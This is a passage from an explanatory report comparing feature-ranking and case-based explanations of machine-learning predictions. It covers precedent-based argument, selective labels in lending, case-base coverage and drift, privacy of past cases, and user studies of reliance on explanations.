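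The first reported result compares the two sets when both had boxes, with average ratings of 1.93 and 1.77 (p = 0.03). This difference could come entirely from the images, because people tended to rate the labels in one set as more correct anyway.

The researchers then separated out seven ambiguous images, such as a pot pie decorated with lemons that the network had labelled "lemon". For the four ambiguous images in one of the sets, boxes raised the average rating from 2.83 to 3.04. The p-value was 0.036 in a one-sided test, or about 0.07 in a two-sided one. This is weak evidence that boxes have any effect, because the researchers chose the category after seeing the ratings and report the effect for only one set.

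If the effect is real, it is not clearly a benefit. Kenny and colleagues consider it better calibration, because the pie has lemons on it and the box shows that the network used them. But the network's answer was still wrong according to the official label. An explanation that makes a wrong answer seem more reasonable could do harm when the user's job is to catch mistakes. The study analysed only misclassified images, so it can't show whether boxes help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

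### Arguing from precedent

Lawyers have a well-developed way of arguing about whether an old decision applies to a new dispute. In the 1980s, Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland at the University of Massachusetts Amherst built it into HYPO, a program for American trade secret disputes. In this line of research, a case consists largely of factors, which are facts that favour one side. For example, it helps the plaintiff if the defendant obtained the secret by deception, and it helps the defendant if the plaintiff had already disclosed the secret to outsiders.

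HYPO constructs an argument in three moves. First, it cites a past case for one side, based on factors that case shares with the present one. Then, for the other side, it points out relevant differences between the two cases and cites cases with the opposite outcome. Finally, it answers these objections for the first side. A later program, CATO, added ways to downplay a difference, for example by arguing that bribing an employee is much like deceiving the owner.

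Prakken and Ratsma (2022), in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, apply this kind of argument to the output of a machine-learning model. Their software takes the model's prediction as given and looks for a past case with the same outcome to cite in its support. The past case c settles the matter for the present case f if

pro(c) ⊆ pro(f) and con(f) ⊆ con(c)

Here pro is the set of factors that favour the predicted outcome, and con is the set against it. The present case must have every favourable factor that the past case had, and no unfavourable factor that the past case lacked. If it meets both conditions, it is at least as strong as the past case, and a different decision would be inconsistent with the earlier one. Any other differences are irrelevant because they only strengthen the present case.

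Take an invented applicant whose loan the model refuses, and a past applicant whom the bank also refused:

| Factor | Favours | Past applicant | Present applicant | Relevant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | Refusal | Yes | Yes | No |
| High debt | Refusal | Yes | No | Yes, a reason for refusal is missing |
| New job | Refusal | No | Yes | No, it strengthens the case for refusal |
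| Long-standing customer | Approval | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guarantor | Approval | No | Yes | Yes, there is a new reason to approve |

The precedent doesn't settle this case, because the present applicant has less debt than the past one and has a guarantor. To defend the refusal, the software could present the new job as replacing the high debt, since both cast doubt on the applicant's ability to repay. It would also have to give a reason why the new job outweighs the guarantor, or state without a reason that the guarantor makes no difference. A loan officer can then see what they would have to accept to treat the two applicants alike, and may well decide that the guarantor should have changed the result.

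For features with more than two values, the software only needs to know whether higher or lower values favour a given outcome. Prakken and Ratsma give an example in which a model predicts that a telecom customer will stay with the company, and the software cites a past customer who stayed. The present customer joined three months later and has spent $21 less in total, which makes him less likely to stay. He is also a man, shares the membership with a partner, pays $7 less per month and uses automatic bank transfers, which make him more likely to stay. The user has to judge whether the differences in favour of staying compensate for those against it.

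The list is easy to read, but it includes being a man, which is an unlikely reason to keep a phone contract. It is there because the researchers derived the directions from simple correlations in the data. A fixed direction also fails for features such as blood pressure, where both high and low values can indicate disease, and for features whose effect depends on another feature. A builder should have someone who knows the field check the direction of every feature.

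The rule also ignores the size of a difference. If the analyst cited the March payment as a precedent for treating today's transfer as legitimate, it wouldn't settle the matter under this rule, because today's amount is €500 larger and larger amounts favour fraud. A difference of €50,000 would count in the same way. The traced adjustments show how much each difference matters; here, the extra €500 adds only 0.01 to the score. An interface could list each difference with its direction and its effect on the score.

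### How often precedents settle a case

Prakken and Ratsma tested their method on 7,032 telecom customers, 8,124 descriptions of mushrooms and 500 applicants to master's programmes. They took each case in turn, with its true outcome, and searched the rest for precedents. In each dataset, more than 91% of the cases had a precedent with no relevant differences, so there were no differences to explain. But for 52% of the telecom customers, the same rule also supported the opposite outcome. Cases often had many equally good precedents, with an average of 77 per telecom customer, which makes the choice of one somewhat arbitrary.

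They also checked whether a supporting precedent is a sign that a model's prediction is right:

| Share of predictions with a precedent that has no relevant differences | Telecom customers | Master's applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 96.9% | 95.1% |
| Wrong predictions | 93.5% | 68.8% |

The lack of such a precedent is a useful warning with the master's applicants, but it means very little with the telecom customers, because the software can find a precedent for almost any prediction about them. Contradictory precedents were more informative for the telecom customers. The model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.891 for customers whose precedents all had the same outcome and 0.722 for the others. The software should therefore also show a case with the opposite outcome whenever one applies.

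Before using the method, a builder can count how many past cases have a precedent for the opposite outcome. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, applied the underlying theory to several datasets and found that it suits some types of dataset better than others. Peters, Bex and Prakken, in *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation*, modified the method to handle inconsistent outcome labels better.

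An argument from precedent shows whether a prediction is defensible in light of past decisions, but it is not a faithful explanation of the model. Prakken and Ratsma acknowledge that their software has no access to the model's internal workings and that its argument can differ completely from the way the model reached its prediction. Such an argument can help a loan officer who is reviewing a refusal, but not a lender who has to state the model's reasons in a refusal letter. Prakken and Ratsma didn't test the explanations on users, and they expect that people will need shorter ones, since their mushroom example compares two specimens on 21 features.

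A display can borrow from legal practice without presenting a whole argument. *JudgmentLens* (2026) describes an interface that helps people understand court judgments. The interface first lists the aspects of the judgment that may matter for a comparison, then shows each similar case with its source, similarities, differences and limitations. It doesn't carry the outcome of one case over to another or estimate the chance of success, which makes sense when a reader has only a few court cases to compare.

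## The data each explanation needs

A bank can rank the features of a payment on the day it starts using a new model. To show a similar past payment as well, it needs a record of that payment, a reliable label for its outcome and permission to display both.

| | Feature ranking | Past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Present case | The values of the model's features | The values of the features in the distance function |
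| Access to the model | Queries for LIME and KernelSHAP, the trees themselves for TreeSHAP | None for a search by feature values; SHAP values or activations for a search tied to the model |
| Past records | Usually a reference sample, without outcome labels | Stored cases with feature values, model outputs and outcome labels |
| Coverage | The software produces numbers for any case | Enough labelled cases close to the present one |
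| Permission | To show the person's own data | To show other people's data too |
| Computing cost | Up to thousands of model runs per explanation | A quick search, after preparing the whole case base |
| Work after retraining | Run the new model on the reference sample | Run it on every stored case, and recalculate any SHAP values or activations |
| Routine upkeep | Refresh the reference sample | Add cases, correct labels, delete records on request |

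A bank that buys its fraud scores from another company may have to choose an explanation method based on its access to the model. If the bank pays for each query, the many queries KernelSHAP makes may cost too much, while searching its own past payments by feature values needs none. With large language models, the obstacle is more often access to the training data. Dodge cites GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on a vast amount of text, and warns that designers may have no cheap access to such data, or no access at all.

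If the case base is too large to process after every retraining, Weerts and colleagues suggest keeping a sample or a set of prototypes, but a careless sample distorts the proportions of the outcomes. Suppose 1,000 of a million payments were fraudulent, and the bank keeps all of those but only one in a hundred of the legitimate payments. Fraud then rises from 0.1% to 9.1% of the case base. To correct for this, the software has to count each remaining legitimate payment a hundred times.

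### Cases without an outcome

In the selective labels problem, a decision determines whether the outcome is observed. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of a judge who refuses bail and never finds out what the defendant would have done if released. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that in medicine, only patients who undergo a test get the diagnosis that serves as the label.

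A dataset of past cases can lack outcomes for most of them. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) assembled 390,644 loan applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American lender. Only 53,367 (14%) had led to loans with a known repayment outcome.

A worked count shows what this does to a case-based explanation. Suppose a loan officer looks at the 100 past applicants most similar to a new one:

| Past decision | Applicants | Repaid | Defaulted | Outcome unknown |
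|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40 | 36 | 4 | 0 |
| Refused | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

If the case base contains only labelled cases, the officer sees that 36 of 40 similar applicants, or 90%, repaid. The true rate among all 100 similar applicants could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the 60 who were refused would have repaid, to 96%, if all of them would have. It is probably below 90%, because earlier officers may have refused people for good reasons that the stored features don't include, such as an unconvincing explanation of a missed payment.

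Mansouri narrows such a range by assuming a limit, Γ, on how much the odds of an outcome can differ between observed and hidden cases with the same features. If a share p of the approved applicants repaid, the share of refused applicants who would have repaid lies between

p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp)

With p = 0.9 and Γ = 3, this gives 75% to 96%, so between 81% and 94% of all 100 applicants would have repaid. The data can't supply Γ, so the builder has to justify it from knowledge of the field or from extra outcomes. Without a good justification, the builder should show the wider range.

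Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't remove the uncertainty caused by hidden outcomes. In Mansouri's simulations, increasing the sample from 1,000 cases to 100,000 cut the average width of the range for a model's risk from 0.614 to 0.147, but the part that came from hidden outcomes stayed at 0.095.

Lenders have long tried to infer the missing outcomes from those of accepted applicants, a practice called reject inference. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) cites a test by Crook and Banasik, who found that the assumptions behind reject inference held only under narrow conditions. The paper deals with automated trading, where the problem is easier because the software can follow the market price after rejecting a trade. To learn the missing outcomes, a lender would have to approve some applicants it would normally refuse. If some of its officers are more lenient than others,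 its own files may also contain useful evidence. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses such differences between decision-makers to compare a model with human judgement.

A builder can pay to find some hidden outcomes. Mansouri hid the outcomes of completed loans and then recovered about 16% of them. Choosing the cases that contributed most to the uncertainty about the model's worst errors removed a median of 61% of that uncertainty, compared with 16% when choosing at random.

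A ranking needs no outcome labels, but the model it describes was trained on them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* constructs an extreme example in which a one-parameter model is retrained only on the cases it accepts, all of which turn out well. Its error on those cases falls as the parameter grows, so retraining pushes the parameter to the highest value allowed. A ranking would accurately show the growing effect of the corresponding feature, but not that the evidence for it was one-sided.

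Testing the model on accepted cases won't reliably expose the fault either. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved applicants misrepresented how accurate and fair lending models were for all applicants. Mansouri compared three models, and the one that did best on the worst 5% of errors among issued loans did worst when the estimate covered all applicants. That estimate extrapolates to people who never got loans, so it is better evidence that testing on accepted cases can mislead than of which model to choose.

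### Marking what the bank doesn't know

Leaving unlabelled cases out of the case base makes the problem invisible. It is better to keep them and record why each has no verified outcome:

| Status | Example | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | An analyst phoned the customer | Among the outcomes |
| Assumed | No customer has complained about the payment | Separately from verified outcomes |
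| Pending | The loan has two years left to run | As unknown |
| Hidden | The patient went to another hospital afterwards | As unknown until someone finds the record |
| Never occurred | The bank refused the loan | As unknown permanently |

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes between the last two situations. In one, the outcome exists but is hidden, and in the other, it occurs only if the decision-maker accepts the person. A builder can recover a hidden outcome by linking hospital records, for example, but no records can show whether someone would have repaid a loan they never received.

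A plot can show unverified cases as hollow grey points among the coloured ones. The text beside it should give counts, because a percentage alone would leave out the cases with unknown outcomes. For example, it could read "36 of the 40 applicants who received a loan repaid it; 60 similar applicants were refused, so their outcomes are unknown".

Even a verified label may be unreliable. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, from the STANDING Together project, recommends that people who document health data state who chose the labels and how they generated them. It also recommends flagging labels with a high risk of bias, for instance where individuals had discretion or where the label is a proxy, such as the cost of care used to represent the need for care. In fraud detection, if an analyst marked a payment as fraudulent mainly because the model gave it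 a high score, that label repeats the model's prediction, and later analysts will mistake it for independent confirmation. The case base should therefore store how the analyst reached each verdict.

### When no past case is close enough

Of the applications in Mansouri's data, 180,903 had a credit score below 660, LendingClub's minimum at the time, and none led to a loan. For an applicant with a score of 640, the software would therefore find many similar applicants but no similar borrowers. The nearest borrowers would all have higher scores, so their repayments are weak evidence about this applicant.

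Gaps can also appear without any such rule. Suppose a past payment counts as close only if each of five features falls in the same tenth of its range as in the present payment. If the features are independent and evenly spread, one payment in 100,000 qualifies, so a case base of a million contains about ten such payments. If only 14% of those have outcome labels, only one or two are labeled. Weighting the features by their importance to the model eases the problem.

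The basic check compares the distance to the nearest neighbour with the usual distance between past cases. It should include only cases with verified outcomes, because counting refused applicants would make the region below 660 look well covered. It should also measure distance in feature values rather than SHAP values, because a payment unlike any earlier one can have ordinary SHAP values.

The software can also retrieve every case within a fixed distance instead of a fixed number of cases. Where coverage is thin, it then returns few cases or none, so the user can see the gap. A ratio of distances is less suitable for showing thin coverage. Weerts and colleagues describe a trust score by Jiang and colleagues, which divides the distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one by the distance to the predicted class. Distances of 0.02 and 0.01 give a score of 2, and so do distances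 of 20 and 10, even though at those larger distances nothing in the case base resembles the present case.

When the check fails, the interface should display a warning that gives the main difference: "No verified payment is similar enough to compare. The closest was for €7,000, and this one is for €90,000." Showing the closest payment without that warning would encourage the analyst to rely on it. The ranking is still available, but it also needs a warning, because SHAP will divide up the score of any payment, even one far from the model's training data. The analyst should then investigate the payment from scratch.

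Leake cites extensive research on measuring coverage, including a method for deleting cases without reducing coverage. This can shrink a case base, but the remaining cases no longer reflect how common each outcome was, so the software shouldn't count outcomes among them.

### When old cases stop being relevant

Fraudsters change their methods, so a pattern that was harmless two years ago may now be a warning sign. Suppose the software finds 60 past payments similar to one it flagged today. Of the 50 older payments, 40 were legitimate, but only 3 of the 10 from the past six months were. Counting all 60 gives an estimate that 72% of such payments are legitimate, while counting only the recent ones gives 30%.

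Weerts and colleagues propose extending their tool with a date filter or colours showing each case's age. A filter leaves fewer cases, and with ten payments the standard error of that 30% is about 14 percentage points. To choose the filter's period, a builder can take last month's verified payments, predict their outcomes from neighbours in the previous 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, and see which period gives the most accurate predictions. Colours let the analyst notice a change without discarding any cases, but only if there are enough points to show one.

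The newest labelled cases are a biased sample, because some outcomes take longer to establish than others. For example, a bank's customers might report fraud within days, while the bank labels a payment legitimate only after 60 days without a complaint. Suppose the bank processes 300 similar payments over three months, of which 30 are fraudulent. All 30 frauds soon have labels, but of the 270 legitimate payments, only the 90 from the oldest month do. The fraud rate among the labelled cases is therefore 30 out of 120, or 25%, when the true rate is 10%. To avoid this bias, the filter should also leave out payments less than 60 days old. Loan data has the same bias, because a borrower can default in the first year but finishes repaying only at the end of the term.

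Retraining the model also makes stored scores out of date. The March payment is still legitimate, but its score of 0.78 came from the old model. If the new model gives it 0.30, it is no longer an example of a false alarm that the analyst should expect to recur. The interface should show the new score and keep the old one only as a record.

A ranking also goes out of date. If the reference sample contains last year's payments and customers have since started making larger transfers, the amount will look more unusual than it is now. Updating the sample fixes this, but doesn't help if the model has learned patterns that no longer hold.

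### Identifying people from past cases

Removing a name often isn't enough to make a case anonymous. Dodge warns that a combination of details such as gender, race, birth date and location can identify someone indirectly. In a district of 20,000 people whose ages are spread evenly over 80 years, there are about 58,000 possible combinations of sex and exact birth date, so roughly 70% of residents share theirs with no one else. If only the year of birth is given, there are 160 combinations, each shared by about 125 people.

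Anyone who recognises a person in a past case also learns that person's outcome. If an insurance customer works out who Claire is, he knows that she had an accident. Broader categories make people harder to recognise, but they don't protect anyone if everybody who fits the description had the same outcome. Showing counts instead of individual cases is safer but less informative, because "six of ten defaulted" doesn't reveal which six.

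How much the builder should hide depends on who will see the explanation. A fraud analyst who can already open customers' accounts learns little more from seeing the March payment, but the builder may have to show a loan applicant only counts, or nothing.

Images are harder to protect. In *Implicit neural obfuscation for privacy preserving medical image sharing*, Heinrich and Hansen (2024) warn that even a properly anonymised X-ray can be used like a fingerprint to find the same patient in a large pool of scans.

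Montenegro, Silva and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis*, tested how much disguising such images hinders diagnosis. They used 1,795 photographs of the eyes of 115 patients, some of whom had glaucoma. They used one network to recognise the patient in each altered image and another to recognise the disease. The last column gives the second network's F1 score as a percentage.

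| Image | Original patient recognised | Other patient recognised | Glaucoma F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.0% | – | 87.8% |
| Slightly blurred | 69.4% | – | 87.6% |
| Heavily blurred | 19.4% | – | 32.5% |
| Average of 3 patients | 7.1% | 22.9% | 61.5% |
| Average of 12 patients | 0.9% | 15.3% | 32.8% |
| Identity of another patient with the same diagnosis | 1.8% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Average of six such images | 2.6% | 14.4% | 78.8% |

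Heavy blurring destroys most of the evidence for the disease and still leaves one patient in five recognisable. The disease network's accuracy on these images was 75.6%, no better than the score of about 76% it would get by answering "no glaucoma" every time. Giving the eye another patient's identity preserves much more of the evidence but exposes the other patient instead. Averaging six such images reduces that risk, though the result no longer shows any real eye.

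Montenegro and Cardoso (2023), in *Anonymizing Medical Case-Based Explanations through Disentanglement*, avoid borrowing a real person's identity. Their method works as follows:

1. A network turns the image into three lists of numbers, for the patient's identity, the disease and everything else.
2. During training, the network swaps one list for another patient's, generates a new image, and receives a penalty if the other two lists change. This teaches it to keep the three apart.
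3. A second network invents an identity that differs from those of the patients in the data.
4. The first network generates an image from the invented identity and the two original lists.

Altering chest X-rays reduced recognition of the original patient from 77% to 11%. This is below the network's false match rate, since it mistook unaltered X-rays for those of a different patient 14% of the time. Accuracy in detecting fluid around the lungs fell only from 82% to 78%. However, the network recognised only 77% of patients from unaltered images, and a stronger one might recognise more from the altered ones. The disease test covered only one condition, so the altered images could have lost other details that a doctor would want to see.

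### Synthetic cases

Another approach replaces the real cases with synthetic ones. In *Latent Diffusion Models for Privacy-preserving Medical Case-based Explanations*, Campos, Petrychenko and colleagues trained an image generator on chest X-rays and produced 1,000 synthetic ones, half of them with an enlarged heart. For each, they found the most similar real X-ray and used another network to judge whether the two could belong to the same patient. They deleted 161 images that looked too much like a real patient's X-ray.

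A radiologist agreed with the intended diagnosis for 71% of the synthetic images and 76% of the real ones, and rated the two kinds about equally relevant to the test cases. These results are encouraging, but they come from one radiologist and only a few test cases. The procedure also does not guarantee privacy. On real X-rays, the checking network missed about 9% of the pairs that came from the same patient. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the result, would give a stronger guarantee, but Campos and colleagues report that such methods work poorly on images larger than 32 by 32 pixels.

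Synthetic cases also lack the main advantage of past cases, which is a real patient whose diagnosis a doctor confirmed. Their labels record only what the researchers asked the generator to draw. Synthetic X-rays can show a doctor what an enlarged heart looks like, but not how often the model was right about similar patients. Montenegro and Cardoso's method is better suited to showing that, because it alters images of real patients, and each altered image still has a real outcome.

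### Deletion requests

The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, with exceptions such as a legal duty to keep it. Even when a bank must keep a payment record, it might not be allowed to keep showing that record to analysts as an example.

The payment is easy to remove from the case base, but copies may remain in stored lists of neighbours, in saved explanations and in the reference sample for SHAP. A generator of synthetic cases may also have been trained on the record. The builder should give each case an identifier that links all these copies, so that one request can delete them all.

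Deletion can also damage the record of an earlier decision. If an analyst released today's transfer because of the March payment, and the bank then erases that payment, nobody can check what the analyst saw. Saving the counts with each decision, such as "seven of the ten nearest payments were legitimate", preserves much of the reasoning without keeping the other customers' details. A saved feature ranking is easier to manage because it mainly concerns the person whose case it explains.

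### What a ranking can reveal

Attributions can leak information about the model and its training data, even though they don't display anyone else's record. Some methods calculate the gradient, which is how fast the output changes with each feature. For a linear model with 30 features, one gradient reveals all 30 coefficients, whereas someone who sees only the outputs needs 31 queries to work out the whole model. *Translating theory into practice* cites experiments on two sets of small images in which gradients reduced the number of queries needed to copy a network by a factor of 1,000.

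Attributions can also help an attacker work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the model was trained only on patients with a certain disease, knowing that someone was among them reveals their diagnosis. In some of the experiments that *Translating theory into practice* reviews, the attacker only had to measure how much the attributions varied within one explanation. Methods that trace the output back through the network leaked more than methods that alter the input and observe how the output changes, a group that includes LIME and KernelSHAP.

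The risk depends on how many explanations a person can request and how precise those explanations are. A refusal letter that names four factors without numbers reveals very little. If a public web form returns exact attributions for any values entered, an attacker can collect as many as they want.

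## How people reason with rankings and with past cases

An analyst who reads a ranking can check whether each feature deserves the weight the model gave it. With a past case, the analyst has to judge how similar the two payments are, and then what the known outcome of the past payment suggests about the current one. Most experiments record only the final decision, so they can't show how people make these judgments. A few researchers have asked people to think aloud while they decide.

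### Thinking aloud with both kinds

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied 26 people, nearly three quarters of whom often used machine-learning tools or considered themselves experts. Half of them used nine facts, such as age, occupation and weekly working hours, to predict whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year. The others read online biographies and chose which of five professions each person had.

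Participants practised on five cases with feedback, judged 16 cases alone, and then judged the same 16 again with the model's predictions. Eight of these predictions came with a LIME ranking, shown as bars for income and as coloured words for biographies. The other eight came with the two nearest neighbours from the training data, each with the model's prediction and the true outcome. The model was correct on only 62.5% of the cases because the researchers deliberately included many of its errors. Its accuracy on ordinary cases was 81% for income and 75% for biographies.

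| Accuracy | Person alone | Model alone | Person with ranking | Person with two past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 62.5% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Biographies | 60.0% | 62.5% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

When shown past cases, people did better than the model and better than they had done alone, which researchers call complementary performance. They could not have achieved this by copying the nearest neighbour's outcome, which is right only 63% of the time for income and 60% for biographies.

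Chen and colleagues call these figures exploratory. The improvement from past cases over working alone had a p-value of 0.07 for income and 0.04 for biographies. Nobody saw the model's prediction without an explanation, so the effect of a ranking can't be separated from the effect of the prediction. The past cases also came with true outcomes and the model's record on them, which the rankings lacked. Part of the past cases' advantage may come from that extra information, and a builder could show the model's record next to a ranking too.

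Participants were poor judges of which type of explanation helped them. Eleven preferred rankings, ten preferred past cases and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred rankings had decided more accurately with past cases.

### Who was right at first

Since everyone had already judged each case alone, the final answers can be sorted by who was right at the start. These are the counts for both tasks together:

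| Person's first answer | Model's prediction | Final answer right with ranking | Final answer right with past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 13 of 31 (42%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 of 47 (6%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Right | Right | 89 of 95 (94%) | 88 of 88 (100%) |
| Wrong | Right | 25 of 35 (71%) | 26 of 42 (62%) |

When the model was right, people answered correctly in 114 of 130 decisions with each kind of explanation. They did better with past cases than with rankings only when the model was wrong. In those decisions, people shown past cases were right in 34 of 78, down from 38 when they worked alone, while people shown rankings were right in 16 of 78, down from 31.

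### Three reasons to overrule the model

Chen and colleagues identified three ways people came to overrule a prediction: they had a strong view of the outcome, they disagreed with the explanation about the features, or they noticed signs that the model was unreliable on that particular case.

When participants had a strong view, the explanation often didn't matter to them. One participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot, and ignored the prediction that contradicted this. Those with weaker views searched the explanation for faults and usually followed the model if they found none.

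Participants said more often that their own views were weak when they had a ranking. This may be partly because the coloured words in the biographies covered the text that people needed to read. One participant complained that the highlights made them think less, and another scanned the colours instead of reading. People given past cases could read the present case first and look at the past ones afterwards. In the income task, people gave up a correct answer eight times after seeing a ranking. Five of those times, they said they had no strong view of their own, even though they had judged the same person correctly earlier in the session.

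Disagreement over features works differently with the two kinds of explanation. With a ranking, people checked the weights against their own beliefs. Two participants thought age should count for more than education, and another noticed that the model had picked up "university" in a biography but missed "adjunct". Checking helps only if the person's belief is correct and the disagreement matters. In six decisions, the person and the model were both right, but the person switched to a wrong answer after seeing the ranking, mostly because they disputed a detail such as the exact weight of one feature. In four others, people disagreed with the ranking, for instance because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but still gave up a correct answer for the model's wrong one. Few people know exactly how much an occupation should count towards an income prediction, so they can't easily tell a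 wrong weight from one that is merely surprising.

People shown past cases judged how similar they were to the present one, then reasoned from their known outcomes. One participant saw that the present person resembled someone in a past case but worked longer hours, and concluded that the income was above $50,000. Another overruled the prediction "teacher" because the biography mentioned sophisticated art venues, as did the biographies in both past cases, which were of professors. That participant learned from the past cases which detail mattered, and could not have learned this from a ranking, because a ranking contains no outcomes.

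### Signs that the model is unreliable

The clearest sign in the past cases that a prediction might be wrong was that the model had been wrong about both similar cases. The corresponding sign in a ranking was balance, meaning that the features for and against the prediction nearly cancelled out. Chen and colleagues counted a ranking as balanced if the gap between its positive and negative totals was in the smallest quarter of all the gaps.

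| Sign | Present when the model was wrong | Present when the model was right | People right on the model's errors, with the sign | People right on the model's errors, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong about both neighbours | 23 of 78 | 0 of 130 | 20 of 23 | 14 of 55 |
| Balanced ranking | 41 of 78 | 23 of 130 | 9 of 41 | 7 of 37 |

Two mispredicted neighbours were a strong warning, partly because the model had trained on both cases, including their outcomes, and still got them wrong. It had probably not learned to tell such cases apart. The contradiction was also easy to see, because each prediction stood next to the true outcome, and the outcomes suggested what the right answer might be. In eight of the 23 decisions, the person had also been wrong at first, and in seven of those they found the right answer.

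The warning misses most errors, though. If it flagged the same share of errors in a model that is right 80% of the time, it would appear on about 6% of cases. And 130 decisions are too few to show that it never gives a false alarm.

A balanced ranking was also a warning that the model might be wrong, as it was in 64% of the decisions with a balanced ranking and 26% of the others. But people hardly used this warning, and only a few mentioned it. To notice the balance, they would have had to add up the bars on each side, or the shades of two colours scattered through a paragraph. They had little reason to do this because the model's prediction was already on the screen.

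People do add up the bars when they need the total. In *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), twenty students thought aloud as they worked out what a model would predict, with its prediction hidden. When the bars showed whether each feature counted for or against a label, all the students who saw them roughly added them up. They looked mainly at the largest bars and turned to the small ones when the total was close to zero, that is, when the features for and against the label nearly balanced.

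Without signs, the students' reasoning became less consistent. Some guessed each feature's direction and then added up the bars, while others remembered earlier cases with similar values for the most important features. A few looked for patterns only in the sizes of the bars, ignoring the feature values, and some gave up on the explanation. Bin Rawshan and colleagues then tested 335 people online and estimated each person's strategy by finding which simulated strategy best matched their answers. With unsigned bars, 22% to 35% of test sessions, depending on the dataset, best matched a strategy that ignored the explanation. Another 165 people had failed the comprehension questions and didn't take part.

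Their task measures whether people understand the model's output, not whether they can tell when it is wrong. Someone who adds up all the bars correctly arrives at the model's prediction, whether or not it is right. So a fraud analyst could understand a ranking perfectly and still block a legitimate payment that the model had flagged as fraud.

### Accepting a plausible ranking

The typical error with a ranking is to accept a wrong prediction because the reasons sound sensible. People may even reinterpret the case to fit the prediction. One of Chen and colleagues' participants saw the prediction "professor" with medical words highlighted, decided that the person could be a professor of medicine, and accepted the prediction.

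In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021), eleven physicians and three medical students classified single heartbeats from electrocardiograms. In one condition, LIME highlighted the parts of the trace that most influenced the model's prediction. In another, the display showed the heartbeat's 50 nearest neighbours, with their diagnoses and overlaid traces. Each condition included eight correct model predictions and four wrong ones.

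| Share of predictions that participants agreed with | LIME highlights | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 64% | 70% |
| Wrong predictions | 73% | 48% |

With the highlights, seven of the 14 participants leaned towards the right diagnosis and then talked themselves into the model's wrong one. One started to call a beat abnormal, saw that the model had classified it as normal, and then found a small spike and a normal slope to justify the change. The highlights encouraged this because they showed which sections the model had relied on but not what in those sections mattered. One participant asked whether the height or the width of a highlighted section mattered, which the display didn't show.

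The neighbours let participants see whether similar traces had the same diagnosis. When participants didn't follow a wrong prediction, they often wanted more information about the patient instead of choosing another diagnosis. Wanting more information would count as only a partial success in an experiment, but it is good practice in a hospital, and in a bank it leads an analyst to phone the customer. The percentages are rough because each person saw only four wrong predictions and the results varied widely between participants.

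### Trusting an unrepresentative case

When people reason from past cases, they typically err by judging a whole group from one or two outcomes. In Chen and colleagues' study, 33 of the model's 78 errors came with two neighbours that the model had predicted correctly, and people got only nine of those 33 right. Two neighbours are a very small sample. Even if the model is right about only half the cases of some kind, it will be right about both of two randomly picked cases a quarter of the time.

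A single neighbour that the model predicted wrongly can also mislead people. When the model had been right about one neighbour and wrong about the other, it was right about the present case 63% of the time, the same as overall. But these mixed pairs seem to have made people more likely to keep their own wrong answers. When the person had been wrong and the model right, people switched to the model's answer in 21 of 27 decisions with two correctly predicted neighbours, but in only 5 of 15 with a mixed pair.

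*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, reports that example-based explanations have often made people rely more on predictions even when the predictions were wrong. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Chen and colleagues, who point to an earlier experiment in which past cases did no better than rankings. That experiment showed only past cases that the model had predicted correctly, so participants never saw the warning that worked best in Chen and colleagues' experiment, a past case that the model had predicted wrongly.

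The details of a case can also give it more influence than it deserves. An analyst may remember the phone call and the roofer from the March payment better than the fact that seven of the ten nearest payments were fraudulent. Some participants in Chen and colleagues' study were still thinking of a case from the practice round when they judged later ones.

People may also misunderstand why a past case fits badly. In the heartbeat study, one type of abnormal beat made up only 2.7% of the training data, so the search often returned neighbours that looked different from the beat being explained. This confused the participants, who didn't realise that the model had seen too few examples of that type. They understood once the researchers explained it afterwards.

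Past cases influence people even when the outcomes aren't shown. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked 25 intensive-care physicians to think aloud about patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some displays showed how often doctors had chosen each treatment for 100 similar patients. Some physicians reconsidered a treatment when they saw that hardly anyone had chosen it, and seeing that most doctors had chosen it was reassuring. But these displays didn't show what happened to the patients, so physicians could learn from them only that a treatment was common. A fraud tool that shows that analysts released nine of ten similar payments, but not how many proved fraudulent, could likewise lead people to mistake a common decision for a correct one.

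### Surface resemblance and deeper likeness

Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how people find and use similar cases. *A Special Issue Introduction* describes the best-known experiment, by Gick and Holyoak. Participants read about a general who captures a fortress by splitting his army into small groups that attack from different directions. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, but most participants didn't notice that the story contained this solution.

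The two problems have the same structure but differ on the surface, and surface resemblance strongly affects what people remember. *The role of surface and structural similarities* describes an experiment in which people read how melting ice and rising temperatures reinforce each other. This reminded them more often of a structurally different passage about the environment than of a similar feedback loop in another field.

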